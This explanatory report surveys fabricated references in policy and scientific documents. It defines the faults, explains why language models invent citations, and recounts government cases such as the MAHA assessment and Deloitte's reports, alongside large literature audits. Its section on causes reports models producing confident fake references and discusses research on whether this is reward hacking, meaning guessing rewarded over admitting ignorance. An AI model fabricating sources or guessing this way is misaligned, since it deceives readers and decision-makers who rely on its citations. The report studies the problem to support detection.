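# Screening Policy and Scientific Documents for Machine-Fabricated References

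## What a fabricated reference is and how it enters a document

A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist. People made up references before computers could, but most current concern is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These systems generate text by predicting what comes next, and they can produce a complete, correctly formatted reference to an article that nobody wrote. Such references have appeared in government reports, parliamentary submissions and thousands of scientific papers. Researchers often call them "hallucinated". The narrower term "machine-fabricated" fits only where evidence suggests a language model produced the reference.

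### Four faults

In *From existence checking to semantic auditing*, Ansorge (2026) writes that a citation both credits the originator of an idea and lets readers verify a claim. To help readers find the work, a reference usually gives a title, authors, a venue (the journal, conference or publisher), a year and often a DOI. A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent code that a publisher registers for a publication and that should lead to its record. Anyone can do an existence check by comparing these details with a bibliographic database, a searchable index of publications such as Crossref, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar or PubMed. An existence check cannot establish whether the work supports the sentence that cites it. That requires a claim check, in which someone reads the work.

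The examples in the table are all invented. For these examples, suppose that M. Lindqvist and K. Osei published "Nitrate loss from drained peat" in the *Journal of Wetland Chemistry* in 2019 and measured a large loss.

| Fault | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | A reference to a work that does not exist | P. Harmon, "Peat drainage and rural water bills", *Upland Policy Review*, 2021. There is no such author, article or journal. |
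| Hybrid reference | A reference that joins parts of real works | M. Lindqvist and K. Osei, "Peat drainage and infant health", *Journal of Wetland Chemistry*, 2021. The authors and journal are real, but they never published this article. |
| Reference error | A wrong detail in a reference to a real work | The 2019 article, with the year given as 2016. |
| Unsupported citation | A reference to a real work that does not say what the citing text claims | A report cites the 2019 article, every detail correct, for the claim that drained peat loses no nitrate. |

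Researchers define a fabricated reference differently, so a published "hallucination rate" means little without the definition behind it. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, had experts check 300 references from three models. By their broad measure, which counts any inaccuracy, 55.0% were hallucinated; only 28.3% pointed to no existing publication. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, go further and label a reference fake if any one field disagrees with the record, though they allow some variation in names, venues and years. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, look for the title, so they count a hybrid with an invented title as fabricated but not a real title with invented co-authors.

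### Why a language model writes a reference to nothing

A language model learns from a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Training adjusts the model until it predicts well which token follows a given sequence. Each token has a position in a mathematical space. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* explains that words that tend to occur together lie close to each other in this space. The model therefore learns statistical associations rather than a catalogue of publications.

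A language model can easily generate references because they follow a rigid template. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model without a search tool responds when a user asks for sources on a topic. It produces a surname common in the field, a title made of the field's usual terms, and a prestigious venue, each plausible given the preceding text. For a famous paper, the correct reference appears so often in the training text that it is also the most probable continuation. If the paper is obscure or no suitable paper exists, the model still fills the template with plausible details.

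Several measurements fit this account. Xu and colleagues ran 13 models across 40 fields of computer science and found that the share of invalid references rose with the date on the reference, from 27.61% for those dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025. The references that recurred from run to run were mostly to well-known papers. When the models tested by Topaz and colleagues named a real paper with a working identifier, they gave the right journal 97.1% of the time but the right author list only 51.7% of the time. Typically the first author was correct and the co-authors were invented, perhaps because other texts often name only the first author. Identifiers go wrong in a similar way. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports that 21 of the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o attached to fabricated references led to real but unrelated articles.

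A model may fabricate a reference instead of admitting that it has no source because, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues, training and evaluation reward guessing. Some tests give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns, so a model tuned to score well will guess.

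It is less certain whether this incentive causes fabricated references in particular. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve versions of openly available models, some before and some after post-training, the stage at which developers tune a raw model to give answers that people prefer. Fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with post-training. Asking for citations raised it sharply in the post-trained versions but not in the raw ones, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. But Naboulsi had also predicted that the rise would concentrate where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it did not. A model that had only learned to follow instructions would also supply citations on request, whether or not it had real ones. Naboulsi's verdict on the reward explanation is "possibly, but not proven", and the data don't support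 a stronger conclusion.

Models can decline to give references. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 52.1% of the requests on the ground that it could not give reliable details. It had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, 10.2% of all responses, but the rate was 21.3% among the requests it answered.

### What web search changes

A system with web search sends a query, receives text from the pages it finds, and writes its answer with that text as part of its input. If one of the pages holds the full record of a suitable paper, the correct reference becomes by far the most likely output. But the model still generates the reference token by token and can depart from the record.

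Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three search-enabled models the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the complete references. Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. The share of correct fields was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular older ones. This should not happen if search supplies the details, so the models were evidently relying on memory, although search engines' slow indexing of new papers probably explains part of the drop.

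Longer research tasks create more chances for error. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested web addresses cited by search-equipped systems. They classed 3–13% as likely never to have existed, because the addresses failed to load and had no copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. The highest rate, 13.3%, came from a Google "deep research" agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report; the rate for OpenAI's equivalent was 3.5%. The researchers suspect that some agents blend addresses from several pages, but they could not inspect the systems to check. Longer reference lists also seem to raise the risk. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, no tool fabricated references in lists of up to ten, but when the researchers asked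 for longer lists, 17% of ChatGPT-5's references were fabricated, all of them after the eleventh entry.

The newest tests suggest that search helps a great deal. Topaz and colleagues ran their models without search in April and July 2026, and Seifi and Seyfi switched it off in March 2026. By contrast, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, put orthopaedic questions to the ordinary paid service, which determined when to search. Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, asked models with search for literature on eight physics projects.

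| Test | Models | Web search | References to non-existent works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | All 26 models, released 2023–2026 | No | 55.4% |
| Topaz and colleagues | The five models released in 2026 | No | 35.3% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | GPT-5.3; Grok-4; DeepSeek-V3 | No | 27%; 50%; 8% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | ChatGPT-5 | Available | 7.13%, including works not in PubMed |
| Hell and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini, mid-2025 | Yes | 3% |
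| Hell and colleagues | ChatGPT Pro 5.5, July 2026 | Yes | 0 of 40 |

Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) uses these figures as the field's baseline, but newer models have long since replaced both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The table compares different models on different tasks, so the gap between its upper and lower halves does not isolate the effect of search. In the one comparison that held the models fixed, Xu and colleagues found no consistent effect from enabling search, but they also added a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and so cannot separate the two. The July 2026 result, in which all forty references were real and correct in every detail, comes from a single project. If the true fabrication rate were 7%, a set of forty references would contain no fabrications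 about one time in eighteen. Hell and colleagues also found no fabrications in an earlier set of 139 references, which ChatGPT Deep Research supplied in mid-2025 across all eight projects, though 31 had at least one detail wrong. Wrong details have persisted more than fabrications. In the mid-2025 models that Hell and colleagues tested, 64% of references named a real paper with at least one field wrong, and Bernstein and colleagues found only 49.34% of ChatGPT-5's references correct throughout.

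### Evidence that a machine was responsible

The most direct evidence of a chatbot's involvement is text it leaves in the reference. ChatGPT, for example, often adds a tag with its name to the web addresses it supplies, and a writer who pastes the link pastes the tag too. The tag doesn't prove that the reference is false, since chatbots also link to real articles. But when the cited work does not exist, a tagged link is hard to explain unless the chatbot made up the reference.

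Other signs are weaker. They prove that a reference is false but are much less conclusive about who or what wrote it. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, reproduce a reference, taken from a published paper, that contains the phrase "Anticipated for NeurIPS 2024", and another with a preprint number ending in 12345. Denny, Hua and Barbre (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, relied on impossible page ranges, invented titles and misattributed authors to identify machine-made references in computing education papers.

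A missing work alone is even weaker evidence of machine fabrication, because people invent references too. Xu and colleagues found a 2022 security paper, published before ChatGPT was released, that cites an article called "Heimdallr" from a 2021 conference. They checked the complete proceedings and the article is not there. According to Ansorge, paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent papers and sell authorship of them, have often supplied wholly invented reference lists. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a news report on an audit in *The Lancet*, lists paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible origins. Sakai and colleagues point out that Google Scholar and reference-management programs can also hold faulty entries, which authors then copy in good faith.

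The evidence that language models are responsible for fabricated references is much stronger across whole populations of papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked unmatched references, those that a search of bibliographic databases fails to find. The rate stayed roughly level until late 2022 and then climbed, more so in papers whose wording showed signs of AI assistance. The excess over the old level is good evidence that models drove the rise, but it can't establish that a model fabricated any particular reference.

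An unmatched reference may still be real, because databases have gaps and software misreads titles. Xu and colleagues' program flagged 2,530 references in published papers, and a manual search showed that 1,301 of them were valid. A real reference wrongly flagged as fabricated is a false positive. Failed connections can also produce false positives. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* reports that counting unanswered database requests as missing works raised the apparent prevalence of fabrication from 74.2% to 89.8%.

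Two measures describe how well a check performs. Precision is the share of flagged references that are fabricated, and recall is the share of fabricated references that the check flags. If a report contains five fabricated references and a program flags eight references, including four of those five, its precision is four in eight, or 50%, and its recall is four in five, or 80%. The audit that CIDRAP describes had a precision of 91%, so roughly one flag in eleven was mistaken.

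### From the chatbot to the page

A model's output enters a document only when a person, or a program acting for one, puts it there. In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 valid responses, 41.5% of authors admitted to copying ready-made reference entries without checking them. The document then goes through checkpoints, the stages at which an institution can stop or correct it, such as submission to a journal, publication, or tabling in parliament. Most readers of science probably count on peer review as the checkpoint, but in the same survey 76.7% of reviewers did not thoroughly check references.

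## Fabricated references found in government documents

Government reports rarely go through journal peer review, so the drafters and the officials who approve the text may be the only people who can catch a false reference before release. In seven cases that came to light between May 2025 and August 2026, they missed false references that people outside government later found.

### The US children's health assessment

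In May 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission released the "Make Our Children Healthy Again" assessment, which was meant to explain why so many American children have chronic illnesses. The commission intended it as a foundation for policy and planned to follow it with a strategy in August. Kennedy called the science "gold-standard". Freedman (2025) reports in *RFK Jr.’s ‘MAHA report’ revealed to have cited studies that don’t exist* that the assessment is 73 pages long and cites 522 studies.

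A week after the release, NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* reported that seven of the sources (1.3%) do not appear to exist. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counted only four and classed another three as real papers that the assessment misrepresents. Seven is the better figure, because the NOTUS article describes four missing papers by title and three misread ones, and Tuquero probably counted only these examples.

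According to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*, the reporters spent five days checking the citations by searching for titles, reading the contents pages of the journals named, and writing to the people listed as authors. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist, was listed as first author of an article on adolescent anxiety in *JAMA Pediatrics*. She replied that she and her colleagues had worked on the subject but had never published that paper, and the cited issue contains no article with that title. Harold Farber, a specialist in children's lung disease, denied writing a paper on asthma drugs attributed to him. A Google search for its exact title returned only the MAHA assessment.

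Most of the named examples are hybrid references that pair an invented title with a real specialist in a related subject, as one would expect from a language model.

Writing to authors also exposed citations that did not support the assessment's claims, which no title search would have found. The assessment cited a review of antidepressants as evidence that therapy alone works at least as well as psychiatric medicine. Joanne McKenzie, a statistician on that review, told NOTUS that it did not cover psychotherapy. The assessment also applied Mariana Figueiro's study of screens and sleep to children, but the study's subjects were college students, and it appeared in a different journal from the one cited. Dozens of other references had broken links, wrong authors or wrong issue numbers.

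No official admitted that AI wrote the references. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed "formatting issues" and referred the question about AI to the health department, which did not answer Tuquero. The *Washington Post* found that some of the links contained "oaicite", a marker that ChatGPT leaves in its output, and Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* reports dozens of footnotes with the marker. So somebody almost certainly used ChatGPT to gather sources. The markers do not show where each of the seven false references came from, but ChatGPT is the most likely source.

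The administration posted a corrected version within hours, iAfrica reports, and removed all seven references. Health department spokesperson Emily Hilliard called the changes minor and said the substance of the assessment remained the same. Tuquero compared the two versions and found that some claims had changed along with their sources.

| Subject | First version, citing papers that do not exist | Corrected version |
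|---|---|---|
| Adolescent mental health | 20–25% report symptoms of anxiety and 15–20% symptoms of depression | 21% and 17%, from a 2024 report by KFF, a health policy organisation |
| Drug advertising | Antidepressant advertisements list vague symptoms and prompt inappropriate requests from parents | Advertising "is believed to encourage greater use" of psychiatric drugs, from a 2006 study of 1994–2001 data |
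| Asthma | An estimated 25–40% of mild cases are overprescribed | Some evidence of overprescription of oral corticosteroids, with no figure |

The mental health figures barely changed, while the asthma claim no longer included a number. In all three cases the drafters seem to have kept the point and looked for a source to support it. That fixes the citation but reverses the usual order, in which a writer reads the evidence before deciding what to claim. NOTUS later reported new errors in the updated version.

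### Deloitte's welfare-compliance report for Australia

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte A$440,000 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which the government penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The 237-page report came out in July 2025.

The number of known errors grew over several months. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes references to academic papers that do not exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. In November, *Deloitte's AI-tainted Employment Department Report Was Worse Than First Thought* (Australian Financial Review, 2025) raised the number of potentially inaccurate references to 59 and added non-existent laws and a misnamed judge to the list of errors. "Potentially inaccurate" could include a reference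 with a wrong page number, so 59 is not a count of fabricated references.

A researcher who read the report spotted the first problems, and the *Australian Financial Review* made them public in August. Academics were well placed to spot them because a specialist in a small field can notice, without searching, that a cited paper does not exist.

Deloitte made the clearest admission in the seven cases. According to iAfrica, the firm emailed Australia's Department of Finance in September to say that generative AI tools had produced "inaccurate outputs", which led to errors in footnotes and the reference list. The corrected report names the tool as Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models.

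Deloitte also repaid part of its fee, though reports of the amount conflict. iAfrica reports a refund of $290,000 out of $440,000, while Paoli gives $290,000 as the price of the whole report. A$440,000 is worth roughly US$290,000, so iAfrica's refund figure appears to be the full price in US dollars. In the corrected version, Deloitte wrote that the updates "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings, and recommendations". Deloitte was assessing its own work and had a commercial reason to reach that conclusion.

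### Two reports in Newfoundland and Labrador

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had two cases within three months. In August 2025 it released its Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools and post-secondary education. CBC News reported in September that the 418-page document contained at least 15 references to works that do not exist. One cited *Schoolyard Games*, a 2008 film by the National Film Board of Canada. The board never made that film, but the same reference appears in a University of Victoria style guide as an example of how to cite a film.

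Academics who looked at the accord suspected that a language model had made up the references. The film citation doesn't prove this, since a person could have copied a sample entry from a style guide and forgotten to replace it, but that would hardly explain the other fourteen references. The education department acknowledged a small number of potential errors and said that the online version would be corrected.

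The second document was Deloitte's 526-page plan for the province's health workforce, dated May 2025. The province was short of nurses and doctors, and the plan advised its health department on virtual care, incentives to keep staff and the effects of the pandemic. Paoli puts the cost at just under C$1.6 million. In November the *Independent*, a local news outlet, reported that the plan contained false references. According to a later news-agency story, four sources were incorrect or did not exist.

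Its reporters, like those at NOTUS, contacted the people named. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor at Dalhousie University, learned that Deloitte had cited her for a paper that does not exist. She had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors. Other researchers said they had never worked with the people listed as their co-authors. The outlet also could not find a cited article in the database of the *Canadian Journal of Respiratory Therapy*.

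Deloitte Canada denied that AI had written the plan but said it was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". The company did not say that AI produced the false references, but the errors were in the citations, where it acknowledged using AI.

The province asked Deloitte to check every reference, and the firm reissued the plan with corrections. New contract terms on AI followed. By late November, no refund had been publicly announced. Deloitte stood by its recommendations, but that assurance is harder to accept here than in Australia because the *Independent* found that the plan's cost-effectiveness analyses had used made-up papers. Such analyses rely on numbers from earlier studies. If one of those studies does not exist, deleting the reference leaves a number with no source in the analysis, and only redoing the calculation without that number can show whether the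 result holds.

### ENISA's threat reports

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, publishes surveys of who is attacking European networks and how. Two of its surveys from late 2025 contained false references. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), published in October, analysed 4,875 incidents for people who plan security policy and people who run defences. The second survey (ENISA, 2025), published on 6 November, covered threats to public administration.

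References matter more in these surveys than in most government reports. Boutemeur and colleagues link an attack to a state only if a national authority or a trusted security company has already done so, and they cite that source. A reader who wants to know why ENISA associates an intrusion with Russia therefore depends on the footnote.

Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, found that 26 of the 492 footnotes (5.3%) in one of the two surveys were wrong, and the magazine *Der Spiegel* published the finding. According to heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, the researchers first noticed that many passages were incoherent, then clicked on the links and found that many did not work. Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers, said that checking would have taken only one click.

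A dead link alone is weak evidence of fabrication, because organisations often rearrange their websites. The wording of the addresses was stronger evidence. One address, supposedly for a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group, contained the name "APT29", but Microsoft calls that group Midnight Blizzard. Some of the 26 faulty footnotes may still cite real pages that have moved, so 26 is an upper limit on the number of fabricated references among them.

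ENISA admitted "deficiencies", attributed them to human error and said that AI had made only "minor editorial revisions". Neither survey had disclosed this use of AI, according to osna.fm's *EU Cybersecurity Agency’s AI Tools Introduce Errors into Reports*. ENISA could have used AI only for editing and still published invented links, because a model that edits a paragraph writes out the whole paragraph again, including any web addresses, and can change them. Whether this happened is unknown.

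Chiara Gallese, a researcher in AI law quoted by iAfrica, blamed the process rather than the staff's skill, citing the lack of mandatory verification and clear rules on AI use. She inferred this from the published errors, but a failure on this scale suggests that nobody was assigned to open the links.

ENISA corrected both documents but disclosed very little about the reason, and its correction notices do not mention AI. The annual survey's change log has two entries, for December 2025 and January 2026, each with only the words "References edited". The notice on the public administration survey, dated 9 January 2026, mentions "some broken links and typos".

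### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy, published in April 2026, was meant to set the country's approach to AI and establish a formal ethics board. At least six of the 67 sources in its bibliography (9%) were fabricated.

iAfrica takes the count from a letter by Article One, a civil rights group. The news site News24 reported that several of the journals cited were "completely fictitious". False references of this kind are easier to expose than the MAHA hybrids. If the journal itself is invented, a search for its name is enough, whereas a real author and a real journal can reassure a reader who checks no further.

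The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said that unverified AI-generated citations were "the most plausible explanation". He conceded more than the White House did, but he was inferring the cause from the outside, and no drafter is on record as having used a chatbot.

Malatsi withdrew the draft in late April, within weeks of its publication, and promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality assurance. iAfrica describes this as the first time a government formally withdrew an official document over AI hallucinations. In the other cases, the usual response was to issue a corrected version. A draft is probably easier to withdraw because nobody has acted on it yet, and the fabricated references were unusually embarrassing in a policy about AI.

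### Australia's age-assurance trial

In November 2024 Australia's parliament banned social media accounts for children under 16, so platforms needed a way to tell users' ages. The government funded a A$3.48 million trial of the available technology, which a British organisation, the Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS), carried out. The report appeared in August 2025 and fills ten volumes, or about 1,000 pages by Biometric Update's estimate. The main volume, ACCS's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025), concluded that age checks can work in Australia "privately, efficiently and effectively".

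The department responsible for communications, the online safety regulator and the privacy regulator commented on the work before the final version. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Progress update* adds that a stakeholder board discussed the emerging findings. None of them caught the faulty references. They probably focused on the findings and trusted the footnotes, as journal reviewers often do.

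No one objected publicly for a year, until a submission to a Senate inquiry into enforcement of the ban pointed to at least two references that looked like AI hallucinations. The *Guardian* examined the same part of the report, a chapter on new technologies, and found six faulty references. Týden.cz's *Ve zprávě k australskému zákazu sítí pro děti jsou vymyšlené citace* (2026), a Czech news-agency story on the *Guardian*'s analysis, lists DOIs that led nowhere or to unrelated articles, combinations of author, journal and year that matched no publication, and sources that did not support the text. Because the faults vary, not all six references are necessarily fabricated.

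An ACCS spokesperson first denied that AI had played any part in the report. The *Guardian* then found four links elsewhere in the report with tags in their addresses identifying ChatGPT as the source, and the spokesperson conceded that ACCS had used ChatGPT to rework and shorten some paragraphs. ACCS still denies that AI generated any content or citations. It says that the four links are correct and that leaving the ChatGPT tags in them amounted to disclosure.

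That last defence weakens the denial, because the tags suggest that someone used ChatGPT to find sources as well as to tidy prose. But the tags are not direct evidence about the six faulty references, which could have another origin.

ACCS tried to correct the references by sending the *Guardian* a list of the articles it said it had relied on, but the years, authors and journals in that list did not match the original references. ACCS claimed to have viewed one of the articles in March 2025, but one of the article's lead authors told the newspaper that nobody outside could have read it before June. The academic also said that "Jamil", the lead author named in the report, had no part in the article and that ACCS had summarised it wrongly. Whether a person or a machine was at fault, ACCS had not verified the reference, although its spokesperson claimed it had.

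By mid-August 2026 there was no report of a corrected edition. The main conclusions do not depend on the disputed chapter, since most of the report describes ACCS's own tests, including 28,514 trials of facial age estimation with 13 suppliers. However, the chapter's account of future technologies relied on the cited literature for its evidence.

### Detection, delay and effect

| Document | Faults reported | Who caught them | Time after release | AI use | Effect on conclusions |
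|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US children's health assessment | 7 of 522 sources do not exist | Reporters at NOTUS | One week | Inferred from ChatGPT markers | Department says none, but some claims changed |
| Deloitte, Australian welfare compliance | 59 potentially inaccurate references | A researcher, then the press | Within two months | Admitted, including as the cause of errors | None, according to Deloitte |
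| Newfoundland and Labrador, Education Accord | At least 15 references to non-existent works | CBC News | About two weeks | Inferred by academics | None reported |
| Deloitte, Newfoundland and Labrador health workforce | 4 incorrect or non-existent sources | Reporters at the *Independent* | Six months | Admitted for some citations | None, according to Deloitte |
| ENISA threat reports | 26 of 492 footnotes in one report | University researchers | Within about three months | Admitted for editing; inferred for references | Notices mention only references, links and typos |
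| South Africa, draft AI policy | At least 6 of 67 sources | Article One and News24 | Within a month | Inferred by the minister | Government withdrew the draft |
| Australian age-assurance trial | 6 faulty references | A Senate submission, then the *Guardian* | About a year | Admitted for editing; denied for references | None reported |

Only Deloitte has admitted using AI for the references, in its two reports. ENISA and ACCS have admitted using AI for editing. Any other AI use is inferred, and the inference is strong for the US assessment because of the markers and weaker for the Education Accord.

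How long the errors lasted depended less on how hard they were to find than on when someone had a reason to look. Every method that caught them was available on the day of release: clicking the link, searching for the title, checking the journal's contents page, or writing to the author. The errors in the US assessment lasted a week because the document was highly controversial politically and reporters went through it at once. The age-assurance report was a thousand pages long, and the faulty references in one of its side chapters lasted a year, until an inquiry gave someone a reason to read it.

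Outsiders made every discovery in the table, as we would expect, since nearly all publicised cases are discovered by outsiders. Newspapers don't hear about it when an official deletes a false reference from a draft. The table is therefore good evidence that internal checks failed seven times, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

Authors' assurances about their conclusions also call for caution. Authors may keep a conclusion after losing a reference because other evidence supports it, as with the tests in the age-assurance trial. They may also keep it because they had settled on it beforehand and added the reference only for show. The two cases look the same to an outside reader. Only the US assessment has a published comparison of specific claims before and after correction, and it showed changes that the department had not mentioned in its own statement.

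These cases cannot show how common fabricated references are in government documents. Estimating a rate requires a known set of documents, chosen without regard to their errors, and a count of how many contain false references. Publicised cases reach the news because the document is controversial, expensive or embarrassing to its publisher. Routine reports may be just as faulty, but nobody has time to spend days checking their footnotes. Adding more publicised cases, such as the US health department's later notices on teen pregnancy grants or the submissions to parliamentary inquiries, would not remove this bias.

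The shares within each document are hard to compare too. South Africa's 9% is a minimum from a short bibliography, while the 1.3% in the US assessment covers only the nonexistent sources that reporters found in a long list. ENISA's 5.3% includes faulty footnotes of any kind. If NOTUS had counted that way, the dozens of broken links and wrong details in the US assessment would have made its share several times higher.

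## How common fabricated references are in scientific papers

Two research teams have searched millions of scientific papers for fabricated references, and their results differ about 65-fold. Zhao and colleagues estimate that about one in 370 references in biomedical journals in August 2025 was to a work that does not exist. Topaz and colleagues found about one in 24,000 in an audit for *The Lancet*. Both teams searched PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, and reported their results in May 2026. But the *Lancet* audit left out a large group of references that probably contains most of the fabricated ones.

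### The rise in unmatched references

Zhao and colleagues measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen since chatbots appeared, without trying to decide which individual references were fabricated. They used 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers, dated from 2020 onwards, in four collections. One of these, PubMed Central, holds peer-reviewed articles, while the other three hold mostly preprints, which are papers that authors post publicly before peer review.

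The team extracted the title of every reference and found a close match for 95.1% of them in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Many of the rest were non-academic sources or titles that the software had misread. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to set aside the non-academic entries, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Extracting the difficult titles again cut it to 1.54%. They then searched Google Scholar for the remaining references and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or several papers had cited a work with the same title.

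The share of unmatched references was steady from 2020 to late 2022. The team treated that share as the normal level of error and counted only the excess as fabricated. For example, if 0.5% of references were unmatched in 2021 and 0.8% in 2025, the estimated share of fabricated references in 2025 would be 0.3%.

| Collection | Contents | References searched | Estimated share fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number, August 2025 |
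|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in mathematics, physics and computing | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Peer-reviewed biomedical articles | 19.2 million (a 10% sample of papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The team estimates that the four collections contain 146,932 fabricated references for all of 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued until December. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers sampled one paper in ten and evidently scaled up the result. The sample contains 374,807 papers, so sampling error is small, but scaling up multiplies any mistake in the baseline by ten.

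Zhao and colleagues call their figure conservative because they checked only titles. A real title with invented authors counts as a match, and so does an invented title that several papers already cite. But the method assumes that the normal level of error has not changed since 2022. Databases take time to add new works, and a paper from 2025 cites more works from 2024 and 2025 than an older paper can. Some of the rise could come from slow indexing, although the Google Scholar search should have found most of those works.

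Across arXiv subfields, the estimated share of fabricated references rises with the estimated use of language models in writing (a correlation of 0.441). Slow indexing could explain part of this correlation, because fast-moving fields such as computer science use more AI and also cite newer work, which may not be indexed yet. It is a much weaker explanation for why individual papers with more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references.

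### The *Lancet* audit

Topaz began the work after being embarrassed by a fabricated reference in his own commentary. In an interview by 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, he recalls using a chatbot to polish the text and checking all the references afterwards. A journal editor still queried one of them, which the chatbot had made up.

The team audited PubMed Central's Open Access subset, the part of the archive that anyone may reuse. The audit covered 2,471,758 papers published between 1 January 2023 and 18 February 2026, with 125,615,773 references, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). The team kept only the 97.1 million references with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each article it lists. HealthDay (2026) reports that they excluded the other 23%.

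For each remaining reference, the team's software retrieved the record its identifier led to and compared it with the details in the citing paper. A series of filters, including a language model, removed harmless mismatches such as abbreviated titles. The software then searched for each remaining cited title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team classed a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of them, and as a reference error otherwise. CIDRAP reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

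At 91% precision, about 3,700 of the 4,046 were probably flagged correctly. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, complained that the team had validated its system on 500 records but published too little about its methods. A bigger gap is that the team did not estimate recall, so the number of fabricated references it missed is unknown.

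The trend is more reliable than the individual rates because the team used the same method for every year. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 between 1 January and 18 February 2026. A Dutch investigation of more than 136,000 articles, by the weekly magazine *De Groene Amsterdammer* and Utrecht University's Data School, also found a steep rise. According to Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026), the share with a fabricated reference went from one in 1,400 in 2023 to one in 200 in 2026.

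Both large audits found that fabricated references began rising fastest around mid-2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT's release. The *Lancet* team attributes the delay to the 100 to 200 days between a paper's submission and its publication. This accounts for the delay only if most authors started using chatbots near the end of 2023, and it can't explain why the steepest rise began at about the same time in preprints, which appear without that wait. Zhao and colleagues suspect that newer tools that search the web and compile references automatically caused the rise. But web search seems to make each reference less likely to be fabricated, so the more likely reason is that many more authors had begun asking chatbots for references.

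### Why the two estimates are so far apart

The two rates differ partly because they cover different periods. The *Lancet* audit's rate of one in 24,000 is an average over three years, including 2023, when fabricated references were rare. Zhao and colleagues' rate of one in 370 is for August 2025 alone, near the end of the rise. CIDRAP gives the audit's rate for the last quarter of 2025 as 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The team checked about 39 references per paper, so this is about one reference in 7,700. The same calculation gives about one in 12,500 for all of 2025. The audit's rate for August 2025 should lie between these two, which would still make Zhao and colleagues' rate 20 to 35 times as high.

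The audits' definitions explain little of the remaining difference between their results. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the two audits. Both count a reference only if its title is missing from the major databases, but the *Lancet* audit also requires the reference to carry an identifier belonging to another paper. Topaz and colleagues describe the references they flagged as invented titles and authors "paired with identifiers that resolve to unrelated papers".

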